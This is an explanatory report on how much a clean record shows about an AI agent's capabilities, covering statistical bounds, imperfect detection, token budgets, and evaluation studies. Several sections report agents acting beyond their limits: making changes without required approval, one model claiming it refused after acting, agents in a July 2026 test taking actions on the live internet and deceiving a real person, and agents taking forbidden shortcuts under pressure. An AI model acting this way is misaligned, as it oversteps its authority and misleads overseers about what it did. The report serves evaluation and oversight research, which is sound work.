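AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, a clean run gives a ratio of 0.77, which is close to 1, the value that would mean no evidence. If the worrying rate is 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean run favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. Clean results are therefore the strongest evidence for kinds of harm that would be common if the model were unsafe. The table gives the number of independent clean prompts that Kaur finds are needed to meet several standards of evidence.

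| Standard | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the lower rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of a clean result at the worrying rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Favour the lower rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Favour the lower rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. It meets every standard at 1%, only the weakest at 0.1%, and none at 0.01%.

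The 60 occasions in the office would be too few to meet even the weakest standard at a rate of 1%. That standard is hard to meet because Kaur wants to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and both would often produce a month with no uses. Distinguishing 1% from zero, as in the comparison with a blocked agent, is easier.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful output. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, which Kaur presents as a surprising case of a clean run outweighing an observed failure. But both results favor the lower rate in this example, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. By Kaur's formulas, a single failure counts against the model only if the worrying rate is below about 0.27%, and the clean run is the stronger evidence only if that rate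 is above about 0.13%. The surprising case therefore occurs only between those two rates.

#### Does a null result say nothing about capability?

Kaur then makes a much stronger claim about capability, meaning whether a model can produce a harmful output under any method of testing. A reproduced example almost completely settles that it can, but a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is", Kaur writes, because harmful outputs are rare even from a capable model.

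The formula does not support this as a general statement. A model that cannot produce the output is certain to give a clean result. A capable model that produces it at rate p gives a clean result in n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). The chance of a clean result therefore depends on np, the expected number of harmful outputs. When np is 0.1, the capable model comes out clean 90% of the time, so the null result barely separates the two. When np is 1, it comes out clean 37% of the time, and when np is 3, only 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 clean prompts would favour "incapable" by more than 20,000 to 1. Kaur's own table of false reassurances shows the chance of a clean result at that rate falling from 59.4% with 520 prompts to 0.7% with 5,000.

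The claim holds on one reading. A model may show a capability under some method of testing but never produce the output in response to this benchmark's prompts. Its rate on the benchmark is then zero, so the expected count, np, is zero for every n, and more prompts of the same kind will not reveal the capability. An office agent that can make payments but never chooses to is in this position. The problem is a mismatch between the test and the capability, not the rarity of the output.

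*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model as incapable of solving a problem if it fails in all 128 attempts, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 2.3%. These are real attempts, and the office log contains none. Even so, the paper shows that a count of zero can hide ability. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time and would fail in all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time, although it has only improved at steps it could already sometimes do.

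### An agent that does it on some runs and not on others

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tests whether a dangerous agent can be recognized from its first attempt at a task. It uses AgentRelBench, which measures the damage that agents do when the same task is repeated many times. The study covers 2,128 runs by nine models on customer-service and IT tasks in simulated business software. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. When the agent finished, a program compared the database with its starting state and counted any irreversible change outside the scope of the task as damage.

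In one task, the agent was supposed to stop because its next change needed a review board's approval. The software did not enforce this rule, so the agent could make the change without approval. All seven models for which Khurdi reports results on this task did so at least once. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made a change without approval in 5 of 32 runs and behaved correctly in the other 27.

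A tester who ran the task once with Opus 4.6 would therefore see nothing wrong 84% of the time. The chance of two clean runs in a row would be 71%, and the tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. The figure of 18 is uncertain because it is based on only five events. The 95% confidence interval for the damage rate runs from 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 8 to about 55.

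No model caused damage on every run of any task, and Khurdi treats this as a count of zero too. The closest was a model that caused damage in 12 of 16 runs. In the main part of the study, five combinations of model and task produced damage, but none did so on every run. Zero out of five is consistent with up to 45% of such combinations producing damage every time. For all 60 combinations in that part, including those that produced no damage, the bound is 4.9%, the same as for the office agent's 60 occasions.

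Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time, since tasks that always or never did so could not have tested the idea. The study therefore does not measure how common such damage is in ordinary office work, but it shows that a model can behave correctly many times and then do something harmful on the same task with the same data. This can happen because language models choose their words partly at random, and the test used a typical setting for that randomness.

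### Uses that do not reach the record

The calculations so far assume that the company would have seen any payment the agent made. In AgentRelBench, some ways of checking would have missed the unapproved change. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, made the change in 12 of 16 runs and said in all 12 that it had refused, so anyone who read only its messages would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Khurdi had expected other models to do this too, but most of them made the change openly.

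The task's own automatic checker did not do much better. For three of the models, it passed 18 of the 20 runs that caused damage. It checked only two database fields, and in those 18 runs the agent had altered something else, such as a description or a note. Across all seven models, it passed 19 of the 39 runs that caused damage.

The chance that a use, had it happened, would appear in the record is the detection probability, d. For a use to show up, the agent has to act and the record has to catch it, so the rate of recorded uses is p multiplied by d. The chance of a clean record becomes:

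P(no recorded use in n occasions) = (1 − pd)^n

The upper bound on the true rate is the earlier bound divided by d. The bound is 4.9% if the office log catches every payment, 9.7% if it catches half, and 49% if it catches a tenth, as the checker did for those three models. Likelihood ratios also shrink. If the log catches half of all payments, the 60 clean occasions favour "blocked" over "pays 10% of the time" by only 22 to 1, down from 556 to 1.

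The company can measure d by having a person make test payments through the agent's tool and checking whether they appear in the log. If all 20 test payments appear, the formula for zero events, applied to missed payments, gives a d of at least 86% with 95% confidence. Dividing 4.9% by 0.86 gives a bound of 5.7%. Since either the 4.9% or the 86% could be wrong, the company can be only about 90% confident in this bound.

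Test payments have to cover every route the agent could use. If the agent can also pay through a web page that the log does not cover, d is zero for that route. An average of d across all routes is then misleading, because an agent that prefers the web page can keep making payments that never appear in the log. A bank statement would show payments made by any route.

Medical researchers make the same two checks when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The first question concerns d, and the number of patients gives n.

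### Repeats and near-repeats

The formula also assumes that the occasions are independent, so it is unreliable if many of them are nearly the same. Suppose the company tests its agent by sending one invoice 60 times, clearing the agent's memory in between. If the agent never pays, the company has good evidence that the agent rarely pays that invoice. It has hardly any evidence about other invoices, because whatever led the agent not to pay this one, perhaps an unfamiliar supplier or a missing order number, was present all 60 times.

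Opus 4.6 caused damage in 16% of its 32 runs of the approval task and in none of its 192 runs of the other 19 tasks. A tester who left out the approval task would have seen only the 192 clean runs and, by treating them as independent, would have put the upper bound on the damage rate at 1.5%, far below the 16% on the omitted task.

Kaur describes a standard correction from survey research, the design effect. If the occasions come in groups of size m, and ρ measures how similar outcomes within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then:

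effective number of occasions = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 60 invoices came from six suppliers, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. The denominator is then 1.9, so the 60 occasions are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 9%. If the agent treats all invoices from one supplier alike, ρ is 1, the 60 occasions are equivalent to only six, and the upper bound is 39%.

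Kaur calls this method rough when its result is used in a formula for counts, and recommends a model that lets the rate differ between groups. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 7% for the six suppliers when ρ is 0.1. Both methods raise the bound, but a company with no payments cannot estimate ρ from its own record, because every group's count is zero. It has to assume a value or take one from another source. In AgentRelBench, a comparable measure of similarity between runs of the same task was 0.21.

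Many attempts can also amount to a single trial. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response. These prompts form one attack, and an independent repeat would mean starting again with a different person or a new random seed. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* gives a similar warning about test documents that share an author or came from the same prompt.

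### Deciding in advance how much evidence is enough

A company that calculates its upper bound after testing may be tempted to accept whatever bound it gets. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose that evaluators first choose a threshold rate and then test whether the true rate is below it. They argue that evaluators are good at showing that a model can do something but seldom have rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters.

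For the office agent, the threshold might be 5%. The simplest test is to fix the number of occasions at 59 and pass the agent only if it makes no payments. An agent with a rate of 5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. But an agent with a rate of 1%, which the company would be happy to pass, would fail 45% of the time. Statisticians call such a test underpowered, meaning that it often fails to reach a true conclusion. To pass the 1% agent at least 95% of the time while still failing the 5% agent, the company would need 181 occasions and have to allow up to four payments.

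A sequential test can reach a decision sooner. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. In the office, the company could compare a rate of 1% with a rate of 5%. Each occasion without a payment multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each payment divides them by 5, which cancels the effect of 39 occasions without one. The company passes the agent when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 and fails it when the ratio reaches 1 to 19. An agent that makes no payments passes after 72 occasions, so the 60 in the example would be slightly too few. An agent with a true rate of 1% would need roughly 110 occasions on average, compared with 181 for the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when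 the capability is absent.

The plan has to include the stopping rule from the start. Suppose the company uses the simple 59-occasion test, but restarts the count whenever the agent makes a payment and reports the first clean run it gets. Any agent that sometimes skips a payment will pass eventually, whatever its true payment rate.

Testing several capabilities at once also requires more evidence, because each test adds another chance of false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. To make the same claim about ten unused tools, the company would allow each an error of 0.5%. Sixty clean occasions for each tool would then give an upper bound of 8.5%, and getting the bound below 5% would take 104 occasions per tool.

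Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims that went with them.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, searched documents from eight developers, dated between January 2025 and August 2026, for claims that a dangerous event had occurred rarely or never. For three developers, the selected claim came with a count. The last column below shows the result of applying the upper-bound formula to each count.

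| Developer and model | Reported result | Upper bound if the units were independent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 successes in 10 runs of one task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering tasks solved, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

The OpenAI figure is an upper bound on how often the model succeeds at a single task, while the other two are upper bounds on the share of similar tasks that the model could solve given many attempts. Singh warns against treating tasks and attempts as interchangeable trials. Anthropic's 120 attempts, for example, are not 120 independent trials, because they cover only four tasks. The models are now old, and a developer may have had other evidence for its overall judgement.

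None of the claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft included the number of trials, and the search found no suitable document for Mistral. Microsoft, for instance, reported a 0% rate of self-harm failures for Phi-4-Mini. Without the number of trials, a reader cannot tell whether that means no failures in 20 trials or none in 20,000. There may also have been a few failures, since four in 1,000 rounds to 0%. Singh chose one claim per developer and favored reports of zero, so the audit does not show how common it is to omit the number of trials. The missing numbers may also appear elsewhere in the developers' documents.

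## How run length and later changes limit the finding

The company watched its office agent for 30 days, which covered 60 occasions. That number puts an upper bound on how common payments could be. The finding is also limited by how long the agent could work on each occasion before the harness stopped it. Another year of watching would add hundreds of occasions without giving the agent any longer on each.

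Harnesses commonly stop a run once the model has read and written a set number of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Suppose the office agent's token budget is 50,000 per task. Paying an ordinary invoice takes 20,000 tokens, but settling a disputed one takes 200,000 because the agent must first read a contract and months of emails. The agent will therefore never pay a disputed invoice, however long the company watches it. The budget is a technical constraint because it makes the action fail from outside the model, but it blocks only long tasks, and someone can remove it by changing a setting.

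The company can find these cases by checking how each run ended. Suppose the harness cut the agent off on 15 of the 60 occasions, and the agent finished the other 45 by itself. If the company wants to know how often the agent pays under the present budget, all 60 count and the upper bound is still 4.9%. If it plans to raise the budget, only the 45 are informative, and the bound is 6.4%.

### Why early stopping hides long tasks first

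In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied the effect of token budgets in *More compute, more capability*. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. The longer a task took a person, the more tokens the agents needed. Because the pattern held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI thinks the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens, and that wasteful agents don't fully explain the pattern.

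AISI describes the relationship between tokens and human task time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent applies to tokens as a function of human time, a task ten times longer needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples rise faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. Either way, a fixed token budget allows a full attempt at short tasks and cuts off the longest ones first. AISI has tested this relationship only for software and cybersecurity, where individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

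One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, however many runs there were. With enough runs, the formula for zero events would have given an upper bound on the completion rate very close to zero. That bound would have been correct for runs of 10 million tokens but far too low for longer ones.

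### The capability curve

A capability curve shows how often a system succeeds at each budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's study, explains how the researchers drew these curves. They gave six models large budgets on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added data from two sets of cybersecurity tests, which covered up to ten models. Each model attempted each task several times and could submit another answer after a wrong one. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, a summary replaced the earlier parts.

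The researchers did not need a separate experiment for every budget. They noted how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so a run that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at any smaller budget and a success at any larger one. For tasks with a right or wrong answer, the curve is:

success at budget t = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

This assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have worked in the same way until it ran out.

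On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks, or roughly six, only at 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models in the study, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

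AISI had previously used a 2.5-million-token budget to measure how fast AI was improving at cyber tasks. When it used 50 million tokens instead, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. The newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so tests with the smaller budget had underestimated their abilities by more.

If the curve is still rising when the runs stop, the final score is a lower bound on what the system can do. To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues look at the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase:

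slope at the end = [success at full budget − success at half budget] / log₁₀(2)

If success is 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the slope is about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau. All ten models were above that threshold on the narrow cyber tasks, even at 50 million tokens. But the threshold is easy to pass, because with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 355 runs are enough.

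The next table gives the average gain across models when the researchers exceeded the budgets that published tests typically use. The last column converts each gain to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens so that the rows can be compared.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
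| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, the models gained only 1.3 points, but their budget grew by only 37%, so the small gain does not show that they had reached a plateau. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems, and the models differed widely.

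### When more tokens do not help

HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, is the clearest counter-example. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing over 600 times as many tokens barely raised them. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The models had no tools for checking their answers on HealthBench.

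A plateau like this is much better evidence of a limit than a low score at a single budget. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the plateau applies to their set-up, and that different tools or a different way of spending tokens might still raise the score. The height of the plateau also matters. On "The Last Ones", the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

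Some plateaus come from the test. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, the model DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 43.9% on one benchmark whether the researchers counted only the first 80 cents of spending per task or all of it. The flat result is weak evidence about the model, because a low spending limit stopped its runs before they could cost much more than that. On another of the study's benchmarks, which tests the defence of computer systems, the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best.

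More recent work suggests that many agents have not reached a plateau on long tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that all of them kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, although the gains shrank. Past a certain point, starting fresh attempts helped more than continuing a single one. Extra attempts can therefore make up for short runs on some tasks, but not on tasks that no short run can finish.

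The right budget also depends on the model, because a budget large enough to test one model fairly may stop another before it finishes. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for laying out electronic circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 using 34.5 million.

The office agent needs a different test because its log contains no payment attempts from which to plot a success curve. If the agent could pay but chose not to, a longer run might change nothing. The company can still check whether the agent was getting closer to paying when its runs ended. If it was opening contracts and comparing invoice totals when the harness cut it off, the lack of a payment is weak evidence of what it would have done next.

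### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI recorded behaviour that it had not seen in earlier tests. This shows that the absence of a behaviour in older models is weak evidence that newer models will not show it.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks to compare them. Agents using seven models attempted it in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions had caused real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's model Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those 10 runs.

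| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Gökmen (2026) quotes AISI's statement that it had never before seen an AI deceive a real person this seriously without being prompted to.

The test conditions were permissive because AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the instructions were complete. AISI had not prohibited this use of the internet because it had not thought a prohibition clearly necessary for models with safety training.

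Internet access was already standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. In effect, it relied on the record of older models to set the conditions for newer ones. The office company would make the same mistake if it decided that it needed no spending limit and kept to that decision after replacing the model.

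The zero rate for the other five models is weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each, and zero cases in nine runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found the problem especially prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other developers.

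The most serious sequence of actions lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. A test that stopped each run after eight hours could have recorded only part of it.

AISI first noticed the behaviour in the July runs, but it may have occurred earlier. In its report on the incident, AISI said it was checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

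Anthropic had to correct a record of this kind. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had got into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

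The positive results are also limited, since AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. The rate of nine runs in 43 describes Mythos 5 with open internet access, no misuse filters and a very hard task, so it would be a poor estimate for the same model answering office mail. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

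### What can change after the observation period

**The model.** AISI later ran simulated tests for the kind of attack that it had seen in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. Anyone who had relied on GPT-5.5's clean record would have been wrong about both of the later models. (The models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of these results.)

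A different model can also be less inclined to act. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted one of the July runs from a point just before the most serious attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the restarts, while three other models began it in 0% to 13%. Capability does not always rise either. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

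A model can change while its name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one solved a simulated network that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone reading a log that gives only the model's name could not tell that the model had changed.

As Reid and colleagues explain, developers add memory and planning modules to get stronger performance from the same model. If the company gives its office agent a web browser, the agent may gain a second way to reach the bank. Removing a tool can matter just as much. An agent that always forwarded invoices to the accounts department might start paying them if it could no longer forward email.

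A new instruction can make an agent more or less likely to act, but it may not change the behavior completely. When AISI told GPT-6 Astra explicitly that only the listed local systems were part of the test, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

An agent's behaviour over thirty days of routine invoices is weak evidence of how it would handle a final demand from a supplier or an invoice in a foreign currency. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more unusual and less acceptable solutions, so a record from easy work may be an especially unreliable guide to harder work.

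People who trust an agent tend to check it less. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, let more of its actions through automatically. People may also leave a trusted agent different work. In the office, employees had paid 140 of the 200 invoices before the agent reached them. If they chose the urgent ones, the agent was left with only the 60 that were not urgent, and it will have no track record with urgent invoices when the staff start leaving those to it as well.

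If the price of a token halves, a company can double its agent's token budget without spending more. With the same model and instructions, the agent may then be able to finish tasks that the harness used to cut off. AISI expects falling prices to make long runs widely affordable, so a capability that appears only at 50 million tokens may soon be widely available.

### When to discard an old record

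The company can keep relying on its record of no payments if nothing has changed that might affect whether the agent makes payments. It usually does not know why the agent made none, so it should treat a change as relevant unless it has a good reason not to. A record from last year is still useful if the system and its work are the same, but an update can make even yesterday's record obsolete.

| What has changed | What to do with the 60 occasions |
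|---|---|
| Nothing, and the settings confirm it | Keep them all and add new ones |
| The model, including a new version under the same name | Start again from zero |
| Tools or permissions | Start again, unless the change clearly affects neither payments nor the alternatives to paying |
| Instructions | Start again if they affect payments, suppliers or how hard the agent should push to finish a task |
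| A larger token budget | Keep the occasions on which the agent finished by itself |
| The kind of task, or which tasks people leave to the agent | Keep the occasions that resemble the new work |

If only some of the occasions resemble the new work, the company should recalculate the upper bound from those alone. With 40 of the 60, the bound rises from 4.9% to 7.2%. The company should choose the 40 by looking at the invoices and the settings, before it looks at how the agent handled them.

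Starting again means the old occasions no longer count towards the new rate of use, but they can still help the company decide what to test. AISI built its later simulations around what had gone wrong in July. It considers past incidents a valuable guide, but says that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

Records from before and after a new safeguard should also be counted separately. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. AISI now restricts internet access more tightly and monitors runs as they happen. If the new tests show no unsanctioned actions on the live internet, the restrictions may be the reason, and the models may be just as inclined to take such actions as before.

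None of this is possible unless someone has recorded the conditions. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that evaluators should be able to say months later which version ran, how it was configured, and what changed. For the office agent, each log entry would need the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the standing instructions, the token budget and the reason the run ended. If the company has only the model's name and a count of tasks, it cannot tell which of the 60 occasions still apply, and it should start the count again.

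## Whether the agent had a reason to use the capability

Suppose that on all 60 occasions the office agent forwarded the invoice to the accounts department, and that forwarding finished the task in fewer steps than paying. To find out whether this easier route explains why the agent never paid, the company has to keep the agent's ability to pay unchanged and vary how much a payment would help.

### Food at the end of a maze

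Psychologists developed this kind of experiment with animals. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze full of dead ends once a day for 17 days. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the unrewarded rats. On the eleventh day, Tolman and Honzik put food at the end for this group too, and almost at once these rats made as few wrong turns as those that had found food from the start.

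The third group had learned much of the maze while wandering about, but until the food arrived they had no reason to take the shortest way. Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats that always found food had needed many days to do as well as the third group did after one or two meals, so the third group can hardly have learned the route from those meals. Anyone who had stopped watching after ten days could have concluded that the third group had not learned the maze.

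The comparison group that never found food shows that a few more days in the maze would not have produced the rats' sudden improvement. If the company updates the model in the same month that it gives the office agent a reason to pay bills, and the agent starts paying them, nobody can tell which change was responsible. So the model, tools, permissions and token budget all have to stay the same.

It also helps to choose an easy task. To measure the propensities of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions simple enough that a wrong answer would usually reflect the model's leaning rather than a lack of ability. A routine invoice from a known supplier is a better test than a disputed one in a foreign currency.

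### Blocking the official route

The May 2026 study *Instrumental Choices* did something similar with AI agents. Its seven tasks resemble ordinary computer work, such as checking an audit report or answering support tickets. Each has an official route and a shortcut, and in most conditions the shortcut breaks a rule. In the task closest to the office example, a team is running out of credit for its cloud services. The agent can scale the services down and request an extension, which is the official route, or it can move credit from another team without the finance department's approval.

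The researchers left the rules, logs and tools in the agent's workspace for it to find. The instructions stated the goal but did not mention the shortcut. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. A program then checked the system's final state to see whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had taken the shortcut.

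| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Baseline, with the stakes described as critical | 4 |
| Baseline, with the stakes described as critical and existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful, official route open | 17 |
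| Shortcut permitted but useless, official route open | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

The study gives the counts of 4 and 37, and the others follow from the differences and the total of 86 that it reports.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising shortcut use from 1.9% to 17.6%. In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, use was 7.6 percentage points lower when it no longer helped with the task. This comparison is the most like the food in the maze. Describing the stakes as critical made no difference.

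Even with permission, agents did not use a useful shortcut in 193 of 210 runs, probably because they didn't need it. Across the seven conditions with an open official route, they succeeded by that route in 95.7% of runs. Like the office agent's log, a log from those runs would show a working tool that the agent was allowed to use but hardly ever used.

However, agents often avoided the shortcut even when they had a reason to take it. When the official route was blocked, they avoided it in 173 of 210 runs, and most of those runs ended with the task unfinished. In one run of the budget task, GPT-5.5 scaled down the services, found that it was still 500 credits short, and reported the shortfall, explaining that a transfer would need the finance department's approval. GLM-5.1, facing the same shortfall, transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort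 it out later.

The researchers also examined the 86 runs that the program had flagged and judged that 83 contained a shortcut taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, so most of these agents took the shortcut only after the official route had failed. In 69 of the 83, the agent had opened a document stating the rule or the limits of its authority. Two of the three doubtful cases came from the blocked condition, and leaving them out would lower its count from 37 to 35.

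#### The two models that never took the shortcut

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts taken. If the 168 runs were independent, the upper bound on each model's rate of use would be 1.8%. But those runs include conditions in which even the other models seldom took the shortcut. Each model had only 21 runs with the official route blocked, and taking no shortcuts in 21 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 13%.

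The zeros are also poor evidence that the two models could not have taken the shortcuts. In its report on the budget task, GPT-5.5 mentions the transfer and gives the rule as its reason for not making it, which suggests that it was following an instruction. In other tasks, the shortcut took more technical skill, and a model might have avoided it because it was too difficult.

The study blocked the official route while forbidding the shortcut, and permitted the shortcut while leaving the official route open, but it never blocked the official route while permitting the shortcut. That condition would have helped to tell these explanations apart. If a model still did not use the shortcut, neither an available alternative nor a rule could explain why, so inability or a trained reluctance would become much more likely.

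The researchers list several limits of their study. The tasks are short, with no real users and no lasting consequences. Each combination of model, task and condition had only three runs, and developers may change the models. Blocking the official route also tests whether an agent can get around the block, so the effect partly depends on capability. Because the study records only behaviour, it cannot establish why a model acted as it did. The researchers warn against reading the rates as estimates of risk in real use.

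### Pressure and harmless names

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found far higher rates. It gave twelve models simulated tools in four areas where misuse could be disastrous: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the spread of AI systems beyond human control. Each scenario had a safe tool and a harmful tool that did the same job. The researchers told the agent that both would work, forbade the harmful one and described the damage it would do.

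The agent then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The six kinds of pressure were shortage of time, financial losses, lack of resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, and hints that nobody was checking its work any more. Combining these with 979 basic scenarios gives the benchmark 5,874 tasks. An agent's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool at least once.

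| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmful tool with a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

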